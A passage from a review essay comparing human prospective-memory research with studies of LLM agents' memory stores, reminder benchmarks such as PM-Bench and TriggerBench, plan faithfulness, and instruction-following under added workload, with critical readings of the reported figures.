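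*Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) describes a Prospective Intention Store (PIS), which records each intention as a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). For a request to take medicine at 21:00, the trigger is the time. At each step, the system adds new intentions, updates any that the user has revised, and narrows the list to those that could be due. Ordinary code checks clock times. For events, the system asks the model whether the cue has occurred.

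Zhao and Wu tested the store on PM-Bench, the simulated week of errands, which scores agents with the F1 measure above. DeepSeek-Chat scored 82.9% with the store and 67.7% without it. Gemma-E2B, a model small enough to run on a phone or laptop, improved from 4.2% to 66.2% with the store. Memory systems that retrieve notes related to the current situation scored between 46.5% and 58.3% with DeepSeek-Chat, worse than using no store. This resembles the failure of cue-only reminders in people, since having relevant information available did not lead to the right action. But the retrieved notes could also have distracted the model or been out of date.

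The trigger-action format may not have produced the gain, because PIS also tracks cancellations, looks up information that the agent would otherwise have to seek out, and marks finished tasks so that they do not come up again. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* describes a competing system, PRO-MEMORY, which stores a goal and, where there is one, a condition for acting on it, but chooses the action only when an opportunity arises. PRO-MEMORY raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the same benchmark from 52.2% to 76.0%, so a system can make large gains without deciding on the action in advance. The two studies used different models, so their scores do not show which design is better.

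Both systems also make the task easier by having the model check its intentions at every step. The model only has to answer whether the cue has occurred, whereas a person with an if-then plan has to notice the cue while thinking about something else. The experiment proposed above includes no such check, so the agent has to notice its own edits.

### Plans that models write for themselves

The closest match to a human implementation intention is a plan that the model writes for itself, such as the running list of pending intentions in PM-Bench. When Liu and Gabriel had agents keep this list, the average score across eight models rose only from 60.0% to 62.8%, with six models improving and two getting worse.

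The improvement seems to come entirely from fewer mistaken actions, which fell from 199 to 134 across the eight models. If each of the 81 scored tasks counts once per model, the published totals imply that the agents carried out about 358 of 648 tasks on time, both with and without the list. If-then plans help people mainly by making them act on more of their opportunities, which the lists do not appear to have done for the agents. The lists named cues and actions, but the agents did not have to write them as if-then sentences.

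*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, published in September 2026, measures directly whether agents follow their own plans. Three models wrote plans for tasks from four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites), and SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs). The plan stayed in the context while the agent worked, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. A program matched the agent's actions to the steps of its plan. A run counted as faithful only if the agent carried out every step that the program could check, in the planned order, with other actions allowed in between.

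The table shows how often agents met this standard. It also gives DeepSeek-V4's success rates when the model worked without a plan, with its plan in the context, and with software that made it follow a fixed plan.

| Benchmark | Faithful runs, range across three models | Success without a plan | Success with a plan in context | Success with a fixed plan enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 44% | 48% | 56% |
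| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 38% | 36% | 37% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 46% | 47% | 37% |

On ALFWorld, agents kept to between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable under such a strict standard. An agent with a constant 80% chance of carrying out each step would complete 41% of four-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans. For some models, the decline on ALFWorld is steeper than that, but longer plans may also belong to harder tasks.

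Whether an agent has followed its plan seems hard to judge. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and their agreement was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program agreed with them about as well, at 0.31 and 0.34. The exact percentages therefore deserve less confidence than the overall finding that agents often depart from their plans.

An agent is sometimes right to depart from a plan, because it may learn something that makes the plan obsolete. On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 did worse when the software held it to a fixed plan. One of the study's largest gains, from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, came from software that carried out several alternative plans and chose the best result. Because this gave the agent extra attempts, the gain is weak evidence that following one plan faithfully would help as much.

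People also fail to act on intentions that they still remember. In the F10 experiment, students without a reminder later recalled 89% of the words, and 92% knew which key to press, but they had responded to only 31% of the targets. The agents likewise departed from plans that were still available to them.

The sizes of the two gaps are not comparable because the standards for success were very different. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) followed 332 people for two weeks after they wrote three goals or received three from a language model. Those who wrote their own goals reported acting on 1.95 of them on average, compared with 1.43 for those given the model's goals. One concrete action was enough for a goal to count, whereas an agent had to complete every checkable step in order. The agents' plans also differed from if-then plans, in which the cue is an event in the world. They were mostly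 sequences of steps, in which finishing one step is the cue for the next.

The same study suggests that authorship matters more for goals than it seems to for if-then plans, even though the model's goals contained more numbers, deadlines and concrete actions. Whether authorship matters for language models is unknown. None of the conditions in the September study gave an agent a plan that another model had written. Swapping plans between agents working on the same task would show whether a model follows its own plan better than an equally good one written by another agent.

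## Acting at the right moment and only then

Like a person, an agent that has a plan in its context still has to recognise when to act on it and avoid acting on it at other times.

### Watching for a cue and being reminded by it

According to McDaniel and Einstein's multiprocess framework, people sometimes watch for a cue, and sometimes the cue brings the intention to mind. McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues (2015), in *Dual pathways to prospective remembering*, call the first process monitoring and the second spontaneous retrieval. Someone who decides to press the slash key when they see "rake" associates the word with the key. If they later read "rake" and think about its meaning, the key press may "pop" into mind.

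Psychologists call a cue focal if the ongoing task already makes people process it much as they did when they formed the intention. When people are judging whether letter strings are words, the word "rake" is a focal cue, while a word's first letter is non-focal.

One group of researchers tested whether people can succeed without monitoring by showing the target only once, after more than 500 word judgements. By then most participants had stopped watching for it. Participants still did well with a focal target but very badly with a non-focal one, for which success depended on whether they happened to be monitoring at about that time.

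In another experiment, 82 participants had an intention that applied only to a later part of the session, so they had no reason to look for the cue earlier. The researchers stopped them at various points and asked what they were thinking about. Nobody mentioned the intention before the first cue appeared, but about 40% did when stopped just after it. A cue can therefore bring an intention to mind when the person should not act on it.

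A language model has no obvious equivalent of forgetting to check for a cue. Attention compares each new position with the earlier text whether or not an instruction is pending, so a cue that matches an instruction well could reactivate it without a separate search. This roughly resembles spontaneous retrieval. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can also check whether anything said earlier has become relevant, which is closer to monitoring and uses extra tokens. Scores alone cannot distinguish these two processes, but they can show which cues a model responds to.

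### Knowing where the cello is and mentioning it

TriggerBench contains 1,265 tasks built from 488 scenarios. Each task pairs an early remark by the user with a later message that makes that remark relevant. The standard dialogues average about 16 turns and 2,500 tokens.

| Kind of task | Early remark | Later message | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | The user is sharing their screen with a client | They are about to open their bank account | Tell them to stop sharing first |
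| Timing | Cell samples must go into a centrifuge in 45 minutes | 38 minutes later, they are leaving for lunch | Tell them to move the samples first |
| Following rules | The user must not place a takeaway order above $50 | They ask for an $85 sushi platter | Point out the limit |
| Resuming work | The user stops writing a performance review to help a cousin with maths | The maths problem is finished | Suggest returning to the review |
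| Safe coding | The user has switched off an administrator check to find a bug | They ask to release the software | Tell them to restore the check first |

To check that each scenario was solvable but not obvious, Zhang and colleagues required GPT-4.1 to give the right reminder when it saw only the early remark and the final message, and to miss it when it saw only the final message. GPT-4o then judged whether each tested model's response contained the reminder. On a sample of 104 responses, GPT-4o agreed with each of two human annotators at least 93% of the time.

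Every scenario also has an "overloaded" version, which adds an unrelated request, such as one for a Thai restaurant, to the final message. Three of the five kinds of task also have a negative control, in which the reminder is no longer needed. For 440 scenarios, there is a direct memory question about the same dialogue.

GPT-4o answered at least 98% of these direct questions correctly in dialogues of up to 100,000 tokens. Over the same range, the share of reminders it gave without being asked fell from above 90% to below 40%. Much of this loss occurs even without a long conversation. The figure above 90% comes from dialogues containing little more than the remark and the final message. In the standard dialogues, GPT-4o gave only 63% of the reminders across all five kinds of task. The share given by Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open-weight model that reasons before answering, fell from 96% to 44%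 as the context grew.

These results show that GPT-4o could find the information when asked. But the direct question both prompts a search and names what to search for, so the results do not show that recognising the moment was the model's only problem. A question such as "Is there anything I should remember before I go?" would prompt a search without mentioning the cello. If models did well on that question, their difficulty would lie mostly in knowing when to search.

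In all but the coding tasks, the system prompt told the models to watch for approaching commitments, interrupted work, objects the user might leave behind and rules the user was about to break. In these tasks, the models had a standing instruction to give reminders but received no request for one at the moment of action.

GPT-4.1 scored much higher when the request was more specific. In some versions, Zhang and colleagues extended the early remark with a sentence that asked for a "heads-up" if the user seemed to have forgotten. On the state-tracking tasks, this sentence raised the model's score from 57.4% to 100%. With 40,000 tokens of context, the score rose from 31.5% to 80.6%. On the timing tasks in standard dialogues, a similar sentence raised the score from 58.7% to 81.1%.

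This suggests that part of what looks like forgetting is a failure to form an intention. Participants in a laboratory experiment on prospective memory know that they have something to do later, whereas GPT-4.1, without the added sentence, has to infer that a remark about a trunk or a screen will call for action. The added sentence makes the task closer to the human one, and GPT-4.1 does much better. Even with an explicit request, it still missed about a fifth of the state-tracking reminders in the longer context.

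The added sentence named the response but described the occasion only vaguely, without mentioning arriving anywhere or opening a bank account. GPT-4.1 therefore did not need the exact cue specified in advance. The sentence also lowered the model's score from 82.4% to 73.2% on the state-tracking controls, where it should have stayed silent.

GPT-4o also did better when it wrote its own reply to the early remark than when it was given a ready-made one. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better if they produced it themselves. A simpler explanation is that the model's own reply may have repeated or expanded on the remark, leaving more text about it in the context.

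### When the cue repeats the words of the rule

GPT-4o's performance on the rule tasks hardly declined. It still caught about 90% of violations at 100,000 tokens, while its scores on the other kinds of task in the comparison fell sharply. In 95% of the rule tasks, the early remark and the later message share at least one content word, whereas at least 94% of pairs in the state-tracking, timing and resumption tasks share none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shared words act as a retrieval cue and turn the task into something like a memory question.

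However, GPT-4.1 must be doing more than matching words. If it only matched words, it would object to a $25 sandwich as readily as to an $85 sushi platter, because both requests mention an order and a price. But it stayed silent on 78% of the controls in which the user had not broken the rule, and on 69% of them with 40,000 tokens of context. Shared words may trigger recall of the rule, but in most cases GPT-4.1 then responded correctly to whether the rule applied.

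Shared words are not always necessary either. In standard dialogues, GPT-4.1 gave 96% of the reminders to resume interrupted work, even though the remark and the later message almost never share a content word. But in those dialogues the user says outright that they will return to the work later, so the model doesn't have to infer the intention. The model has the same advantage in the rule tasks, because wording such as "I must not" makes it clear that the remark applies to the future. Such explicit wording could explain some of the resistance to fading that Zhang and colleagues attribute to vocabulary.

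An experiment could separate the two by keeping the rule and changing only the later message. The user could say "Get me the Deluxe Sushi Platter. It's $85." instead of asking to "place an order" for a platter costing "85 dollars". If GPT-4o then failed at 100,000 tokens as often as it does on other tasks, the shared words would explain most of its success with the original message.

A model that succeeded by matching shared words would still resemble people, at least in behaviour. Someone who presses a key on seeing "rake" is also matching a word to one they learned earlier, and psychologists count this as prospective memory. The multiprocess framework predicts that people perform better when the cue they meet overlaps more with the cue they stored. But this resemblance is little evidence that the model holds anything like an intention, because an ordinary search engine also benefits from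 shared words.

In TriggerBench, a commitment and the message that later makes it relevant may also share words less often than they would in ordinary conversation. In *Memory That Looks Forward*, Groff (2026) had a language model write 48 dialogues without checking how similar the two were, then ranked the earlier turns by their similarity to the later message. The commitment fell in the bottom half in only 17% of dialogues in the first batch and 29% in the second. But even in the easier dialogues, similarity search ranked the commitment in its top five only 55% of the time.

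Groff's remedy is a list of open commitments, each with a date or a trigger. The search score for an earlier turn becomes

score = similarity × (1 + 0.3b),

where b is 1 if the turn is linked to a commitment that is due and still open, and 0 otherwise. In the harder dialogues, the commitment reached the top five 95% of the time with this boost and never without it. None of 53 commitments that the user had already dealt with received a boost. Groff built the list from the correct answers, so these figures are a best case, and they measure what the search returned rather than what a model did with it.

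### Reminders that nobody needs

The negative controls test whether a model also stays silent when it should. The table shows how often five model settings gave the reminder in the standard dialogues.

| Model | Reminder due | Reminder due, with an extra request | Reminder no longer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 92.8% | 64.1% | 37.4% |
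| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.2% | 91.6% | 56.1% |

GPT-5.2 at high effort gave 98.2% of the reminders that were due in clean dialogues, but it handled only 43.9% of the negative controls correctly and gave an unneeded reminder in the rest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the most proactive models may have defaulted to always reminding.

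Reasoning does not seem to cause the unneeded reminders. Increasing it made GPT-5.2 much better at giving reminders when the final message contained another request, but left its rate of unneeded reminders almost unchanged. The model may have used its reasoning to check for anything it had missed, which would fit these results, but we cannot confirm this from the scores.

Psychologists have a standard way to separate how well someone tells two situations apart from how willing they are to respond. They calculate

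d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of reminders given when one is due, F is the share given when none is needed, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Using the clean tasks, d′ is about 1.4 for GPT-4.1 and 1.9 for GPT-5.2 at high effort. By this measure, GPT-5.2 is better at telling the situations apart and also far more willing to speak up. The comparison is rough, because two kinds of task have no negative controls.

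Instructions can change how readily a model gives reminders. On a sample of 260 tasks, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "hyper-vigilant" and not to worry about being annoying. It then gave 88% of the reminders that were due, up from 60%, but its rate of unneeded reminders rose from 12% to 47%. When they warned GPT-5.2 that false alarms carried a heavy penalty, its rate of unneeded reminders fell from 58% to 45%, but the share it gave of reminders due alongside another request also fell, from 92% to 57%. In both models, d′ for the clean tasks fell slightly, so the instructions changed how readily the models gave reminders without improving their ability to tell when one was due.

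Some of the unneeded reminders may not be mistakes. In one control, the user mentions that the taxi driver has just reminded them to take the cello. The cello is presumably still in the trunk when they arrive, and a friend might mention it again. The system prompt also states that a reminder is better than letting the user forget. Objecting to a $25 order when the limit is $50 would be a much clearer error. GPT-5.2 is the newest model in TriggerBench, and OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 series, so the balance may differ in current models.

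### Finished and outdated intentions in people

People also act on intentions that no longer apply. In *Whoops, I Did It Again*, Scullin, Bugg and McDaniel (2012) asked 73 younger and 72 older adults to press the Q key whenever they saw either of two words, such as "corn" and "dancer". Both age groups responded to at least 90% of these cues. The experimenters then told them this task was finished and they no longer needed to press Q. After a delay, the participants judged another 260 letter strings, which included each cue word five times.

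Ten percent of the younger adults and 26% of the older adults pressed Q again at least once. Eight of the 26 people who did so pressed it every time a cue appeared. Errors were most common when the cue stood out against a coloured background and the ongoing task was the same as before. *Structural Correlates of Commission Errors in Prospective Memory* (Scullin, 2020) reports that about 25% of younger adults and 50% of older adults made at least one error under those conditions. Nobody made an error in an earlier experiment with ordinary cues and a change of task.

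People who made the errors had spent about as long on the screen announcing the end of the task as people who did not, so careless reading of the instructions does not explain the errors. One older participant believed the announcement but said that "the habit had been formed". Scullin and colleagues propose that the cue brings back the finished intention and the person then fails to suppress the action. Older adults who made errors did worse on tests of inhibition than those who did not, which supports this proposal. *The Effect of Implementation Intentions on Prospective Memory Commission Errors* describes a rival explanation, that people keep monitoring for the old cue after the task has ended.

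If-then plans make people more likely to keep acting on an intention after they should have stopped. In *Strengthening encoding via implementation intention formation increases prospective memory commission errors* (Bugg, Scullin and McDaniel, 2013), about half of 110 adults said aloud three times that they would press a key when they saw either of two words against a coloured background, and then imagined doing it. The others wrote down the words and the key, and imagined doing the word-judgement task. Once the key-pressing task was over, the planners were about twice as likely to press the key by mistake. Nine of the 55 planners described their errors as something like a reflex or a habit, compared with one of the 55 others.

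The coloured backgrounds made the cues so easy to notice that both groups responded to about 96% of them while the task was still active. The plan could therefore barely improve the response rate, and the experiment mainly measured its drawback. That drawback probably comes from the same link between cue and action that makes plans useful.

A plan can also become wrong before it is finished. Bugg and colleagues imagine a patient who plans to take a blood-thinning drug on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and whose doctor then changes the prescription to Wednesdays only. Monday still prompts the patient to take the drug, and an extra dose could be dangerous. Bugg and colleagues recommend caution in using if-then plans for actions that are only temporarily relevant or that are harmful if repeated.

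A model that mentions the cello after the matter is settled makes a similar-looking error. Scullin's participants, however, had practised the response, and most of them still didn't repeat it. GPT-5.2 had no practice, gave unneeded reminders in more than half of the controls, and was following a prompt that encouraged it to speak up. Its errors may come more from that prompt than from a failure to switch off an old intention.

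The coding agent would allow a closer comparison. A user could give it the testing rule in either plain or if-then form, let it run the tests after several edits, and then withdraw the rule. If the agent kept testing more often after the if-then version than after the plain one, it would show the same weakness as people with if-then plans.

### How PRO-MEMORY starts and stops an intention

PRO-MEMORY, the system that stores goals and chooses actions later, is meant to prevent both missed and mistaken actions by tracking which goals are still open. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* divides the system's work into four phases, and the last includes retiring goals.

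The first is formation. When new information arrives, the model looks for goals the user wants it to pursue later. For each goal, it records the aim, any condition for acting, whether it is one-off or recurring, and a pointer to the message that supports it. If the user gave no condition, the model leaves that field blank.

In the maintenance phase, an open goal stays on the pending list even if nobody mentions it again. When the user reschedules an appointment, the system keeps the original record and attaches the new message to it, so the model can read both before it acts.

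Initiation means deciding whether it is time to act on a goal. The model selects pending goals that the latest information might affect and rereads the messages linked to them. For each goal, it then decides whether to act, wait, look up a missing fact, mark the goal as satisfied, or mark it as withdrawn. The system leaves the latest message out of the goal's history so that a message that only creates a goal cannot also count as past evidence for acting on it.

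During enactment, the system combines the actions PRO-MEMORY suggests with those the agent proposes, giving priority to the agent's own. A final review can drop proposals that the evidence does not support, but cannot add new ones. If the review drops an action, its goal stays open. Once the agent has acted, the system retires a one-off goal but keeps a recurring one on the list. It also removes any goal the user has withdrawn.

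PM-Bench, the simulated week of errands, includes a call to an insurance desk that the user later cancels. This example shows how these phases fit together, though the times and the intermediate event below are illustrative.

| Time | What the agent learns | Judgement | Pending list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The user wants it to call the insurance desk at 15:00 | New goal | Call insurance desk at 15:00 |
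| 11:00 | A letter about the insurance policy arrives | Wait | Call insurance desk at 15:00 |
| 13:00 | The user cancels the call | Withdrawn | Empty |
| 15:00 | The clock reaches the original time | Nothing to assess | Empty |

At 15:00 the agent should do nothing, even though the original cue has appeared as described. In the published example, PRO-MEMORY proposed nothing. Two systems that retrieve related memories, A-Mem and T-Mem, had proposed the call too early, when related information arrived. Both kept the intention after the cancellation, and A-Mem later proposed the call again. The stored request was relevant each time, but acting on it then was wrong.

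Removing the goal from the list leaves the 09:00 request in the conversation. If the agent can still read the request, it might propose the call on its own at 15:00, and the final review would have to stop it. Similarly, people who see an old cue may have to suppress a finished intention. For young adults, a call they never made may be especially hard to drop. *Forgetting no-longer-relevant prospective memory intentions is (sometimes) harder with age* (Bugg, Scullin and Rauvola) cites evidence that young adults mistakenly act on finished intentions less often when they have carried them out repeatedly than when they have never carried them out.

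The published results on PM-Bench cover five models. The study compares PRO-MEMORY with six other memory systems. The strongest of those six on this benchmark is RWM, a separate agent that watches the main agent and sends it reminders. Converting the published rates into counts shows how many of the 81 scheduled tasks each agent did on time and how many false alarms it had over the simulated week.

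| Model | No added memory | RWM | PRO-MEMORY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35 on time, 18 false alarms | 52 on time, 7 false alarms | 57 on time, 8 false alarms |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 on time, 46 false alarms | 46 on time, 13 false alarms | 52 on time, 6 false alarms |
| GPT-4o | 32 on time, 19 false alarms | 47 on time, 7 false alarms | 48 on time, 5 false alarms |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37 on time, 23 false alarms | 51 on time, 13 false alarms | 56 on time, 8 false alarms |
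| GLM-4.7 | 27 on time, 18 false alarms | 48 on time, 3 false alarms | 47 on time, 4 false alarms |

With PRO-MEMORY, every model did more tasks on time and raised fewer than half as many false alarms as it did without added memory. Ordinary memory retrieval made Claude Haiku 4.5 act more often in general. The number of tasks it did on time rose from 39 to 46, but its false alarms also rose, from 46 to 60.

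The advantage over RWM is less certain. For the two Claude models, PRO-MEMORY also learned from evaluator feedback that the other systems did not receive, given after each simulated day. In repeated tests on three models, PRO-MEMORY led the strongest rival by an average of 3.9 F1 points with this feedback and 1.9 without it. It averaged about 8 false alarms a week with feedback and 11 without.

A second benchmark, ProactiveBench, has agents watch 12 coding and writing sessions and offer help without being asked. Another model judges whether the user would have wanted each offer, and whether the agent was right to stay silent when it made none. With PRO-MEMORY, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed only 6% of the opportunities to help, compared with 25% under RWM and 88% with no added memory, but the judge rejected 39% of its offers. PRO-MEMORY made the agent offer help far more often but hardly improved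 its overall accuracy. Its decisions were correct for 68% of all 233 events, compared with 67% without added memory.

Removing parts of the system gives some idea of why it helps on PM-Bench. When the two Claude models could no longer retire one-off goals after acting on them, their false alarms increased. When Haiku reread only the most recent messages instead of those linked to each goal, its F1 score fell by 8.5 points and its false alarms more than doubled. Discarding all pending goals whenever a new event arrived lowered each Claude model's score by only about two points. For Haiku at least, checking the right evidence before acting seems to have mattered more than keeping goals on a list.

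## Remembering an instruction while doing a hard task

People usually work a little more slowly while also trying to remember to do something else, an effect Smith (2003) studied in *The cost of remembering to remember in event-based prospective memory*. A demanding task can also make people forget what they meant to do. Mittal argues that language models show both effects, and that a reminder fixes the forgetting.

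### What it costs to keep an intention in mind

The slowdown is small, at 30 to 100 milliseconds per item when the cue is non-focal, such as a word's first letter (Loft, 2015). Researchers measure it on items that are not targets, so it reflects the effect of having an intention, not the time taken to act on it. With non-focal cues, shifts in people's response times were related to how many targets they caught, which suggests the extra time was useful. With focal cues, Loft found only weak signs of a slowdown, and it was unrelated to accuracy.

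Smith and colleagues theorize that people must always watch for a cue, but don't have to think about the intention all day. Cohen (2008) explains in *Number of cues influences the cost of remembering to remember* that, under this theory, people might not think of the intention until they have a chance to act on it.

The rival idea that people slow down deliberately comes from *Slow down and remember to remember!* (Heathcote, Loft and Remington, 2015). Anderson, Strube and McDaniel (2019), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Costs in Prospective Memory*, describe it as trading speed for accuracy. If so, the slowdown would not mean that people had less attention for the ongoing task. But attention does seem to run short when the task is hard enough. In *Prospective Memory in the Red Zone*, Strickland had people monitor ships crossing a display, which is very demanding, and found that this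 drew on the same capacity as watching for the cue.

The effects of a demanding situation depend on what makes it demanding. In Meier and Zimmermann's (2015) experiments, reported in *Loads and loads and loads*, having more targets impaired performance on the ongoing task more when the targets were categories, but not when they were specific words. A harder ongoing task made people worse at remembering what they had to do. Load can also cause false alarms. *Mechanisms of Forgetting* cites a study by Matos and colleagues in which inappropriate responses rose from 40% with no load to 74% with a moderate load.

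### If-then plans under load

If an if-then plan makes an action automatic, a hard ongoing task should not weaken it. The experiment where people followed a moving target supports this, but three harder experiments do not. In the first, 64 students judged whether words belonged to categories, and had to press a key whenever they saw either of two words, such as "corn" and "dancer". Half said an if-then plan aloud three times and imagined carrying it out. In some blocks, everyone also had to say a random digit every second.

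The second experiment used a single cue word and added a group who completed the missing half of the instruction aloud, without an if-then plan. The third compared a plan against practice, in which students encountered the target words ten times beforehand and tried to form a habit of responding.

| Experiment and preparation | Targets caught without random digits | Targets caught with random digits |
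|---|---|---|
| 1: if-then plan | 72% | 34% |
| 1: ordinary instruction | 56% | 30% |
| 2: if-then plan | 52% | 25% |
| 2: completing the instruction | 63% | 33% |
| 2: ordinary instruction | 31% | 21% |
| 3: if-then plan | 58% | 17% |
| 3: practice | 54% | 35% |

Plans helped when students only had to judge categories, but the advantage over an ordinary instruction almost disappeared when they also had to say digits. Planners were no faster at the category judgements either, so there was no sign that planning had freed up attention. Each student met only two targets in each condition, so the small differences found with the digit task are uncertain, but the drop among planners appeared in all three experiments.

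The researchers conclude that a plan strengthens the link between cue and action but does not ensure that the person completes the action. A student may see "corn" and think of the key, then forget it while finishing the category judgement and saying the next digit. Einstein (2003) likewise found that people forget intentions rapidly under demanding conditions, and that if-then plans did not reduce this forgetting.

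Other results favour if-then plans. Brewer (2011) gave people an intention to carry out when an activity ended. Dividing their attention generally made them worse at this, but less so if they had made an if-then plan. An earlier experiment with random digits found no decline among people who had made plans, but it allowed five seconds for each item, which may have given them time to recover.

The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. Wieber and colleagues note that studies of whether plans save effort require continuous responses, while studies of prospective memory present cues only occasionally. Someone who is already pressing a button every few seconds has less to interrupt when a cue appears. It is still unclear whether plans make retrieval automatic, according to the review *Improving children's ability to remember intentions*. The evidence does rule out the strongest version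 of the claim, that a plan works equally well however busy the person is.

### Adding work to a formatting rule

Mittal's experiments on language models vary the difficulty of the ongoing task. They use 90 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as "use all capital letters" or "do not use commas". Each prompt contains a small writing task and a formatting rule. Mittal first gave the models these prompts alone, then added a second task with the words "Additionally, please also complete the following". The added tasks were trivia questions, multiple-choice questions, school arithmetic problems and news articles to summarise. The study covers three models, none of them current, and more than 8,000 prompts across all conditions.

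The table shows how often the models followed the rule.

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
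| News summary | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

Compliance fell in all 18 comparisons. Mittal summarises the drop as 2 to 21 points, though the detailed results range from 1.1 to 19.5. Ten of the drops are statistically significant individually, but with 18 comparisons some of these could be flukes. Only five would pass a strict correction that divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 18. Mittal's confidence intervals are also too narrow because they treat three runs with the same 90 rules as 270 separate results.

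Compliance didn't fall steadily as the task got harder. DeepSeek and Llama followed the rule more often with three arithmetic problems than with one. All three models followed it least often with five, but those figures come from the fewest answers, and the interval for o4-mini's 66.7% runs from 54% to 80%.

### Forgetting a rule or misjudging its scope

Some of the failures don't look like forgetting. In one prompt, o4-mini had to write a rap song about Alexander the Great that finished with "Peace!" and no words after it, with the added task of summarising a news article. The model ended the song as instructed and then wrote the summary, and the checker marked the answer as a failure because "Peace!" was no longer at the end. A person given both requests could easily have done the same. In another prompt, the model had to list exactly three dog names as bullet points. It did, then used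 four dashes to set out its arithmetic, and the checker counted seven bullet points.

Mittal read all 187 answers in which a model did the added task correctly but broke a rule it had followed without that task. Mittal classed 169 of them as following the rule in part of the answer. Some were clear mistakes. For example, DeepSeek was told not to use commas in its response, but it left them out of a rewritten sentence and then put two in the arithmetic. Where the rule could reasonably be read as applying only to the writing task, though, a failure may show only that the model and the checker interpreted it differently.

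This ambiguity affects Mittal's claim that models are worst at remembering actions due at the end of an answer. The table shows how many percentage points compliance changed when Mittal added one arithmetic problem.

| Rule | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with a given phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| Write the answer in JSON, a data format | +6 | −17 | −50 |
| Use an exact number of bullet points | −12 | −44 | −11 |
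| Use only capital letters | −17 | −17 | −22 |
| Use no commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Avoid certain words | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| Keep to a word count | 0 | 0 | −6 |

The closing-phrase rule has the largest average drop, but DeepSeek accounts for most of it, and each rule had only six prompts. This is also the rule an added task is most likely to break by accident, because a model that treats the two requests separately will put something after the phrase.

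Mittal suggests that models keep following rules such as avoiding commas because every word gives them another chance to apply the rule. But the capital-letters rule also applies to every word, and all three models followed it less often when given the added task. A simpler explanation for some of the rules that held up is that the added task hardly tests them. An arithmetic solution is unlikely to contain the forbidden words, whether or not the model remembers to avoid them.

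People in Brewer's experiments also had trouble with intentions due when an activity ended, which parallels models' trouble with end-of-answer rules. A fair test of this parallel would need a prompt that says the phrase must come at the very end of the whole response, after every task. Unclear scope cannot explain every effect of added work, however, since models also missed many more of the reminders due in TriggerBench when given an unrelated request.

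### Does the reminder repair the damage?

Reminders help people during a demanding task. Peper and colleagues asked students to watch for either one or four target words while counting syllables. Listing the words on the screen raised the share they caught from 86% to 97% with one target, and from 55% to 83% with four. It also reduced false alarms. The gain may have been smaller with one target because there was little room for improvement. In earlier versions of their experiment, which compared four targets with eight and five with ten, reminders helped, but they did not help more with the longer list.

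Those experiments increased the number of things to remember. Mittal tested something closer to a harder ongoing task. Peper and colleagues cite a study of this kind by Chen and colleagues (2017), in which reminders helped whether the task was easy or hard. *Recent Reminders with Word-Image Information Can Improve Children’s Prospective Memory Performance* argues that reminders should help children more when a task takes up more of their attention, because they can rely on the reminder instead of watching for the cue.

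Mittal's reminder format appears to work even better. With it, the three models followed the rule in 90% to 100% of answers, whatever the added task. But because this format leaves out the original writing task, the average answer with one arithmetic problem was 317 tokens long, compared with 624 in the ordinary format. There was also much less ambiguity about which task the rule applied to.

In most conditions, models also scored higher with the reminder format than with the original prompts and no added task. DeepSeek, for example, reached 100% with the reminder format and three arithmetic problems, compared with about 89% on the original prompts alone. A reminder that only undid the effect of load would have brought it back to about 89%, so the higher score suggests that the new format made the rule itself clearer or easier to follow.

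A second experiment is a fairer test because it compares the same kinds of prompts with and without the closing reminder. For each prompt, the model had to write a short paragraph that followed one, two, three or five formatting rules and solve zero, one or three arithmetic problems. The reminder raised the share of answers that followed every rule by an average of 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek.

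Mittal reports that the effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, and concludes that the reminder becomes unreliable when there are several rules. The full results contain even larger swings for DeepSeek, of 30 points in each direction. But each combination had only ten prompts with the reminder and ten without. If a model follows all the rules 70% of the time regardless, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of

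√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.20,

or 20 points. Chance alone would therefore often produce swings of this size. Averaging over all 12 combinations reduces the standard error to roughly 3 to 5 points, which is still too large to distinguish any of the three average gains from zero.

The matched experiment therefore doesn't show whether the reminder sentence works. With one rule and three arithmetic problems, Llama followed the rule every time without a reminder, so a reminder couldn't improve the result. Mittal also left out the closing-phrase and JSON rules, which had produced the largest drops, because they could clash with other rules. The most useful follow-up would test the original prompts with and without the reminder sentence, changing nothing else.

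### The cost to the work itself

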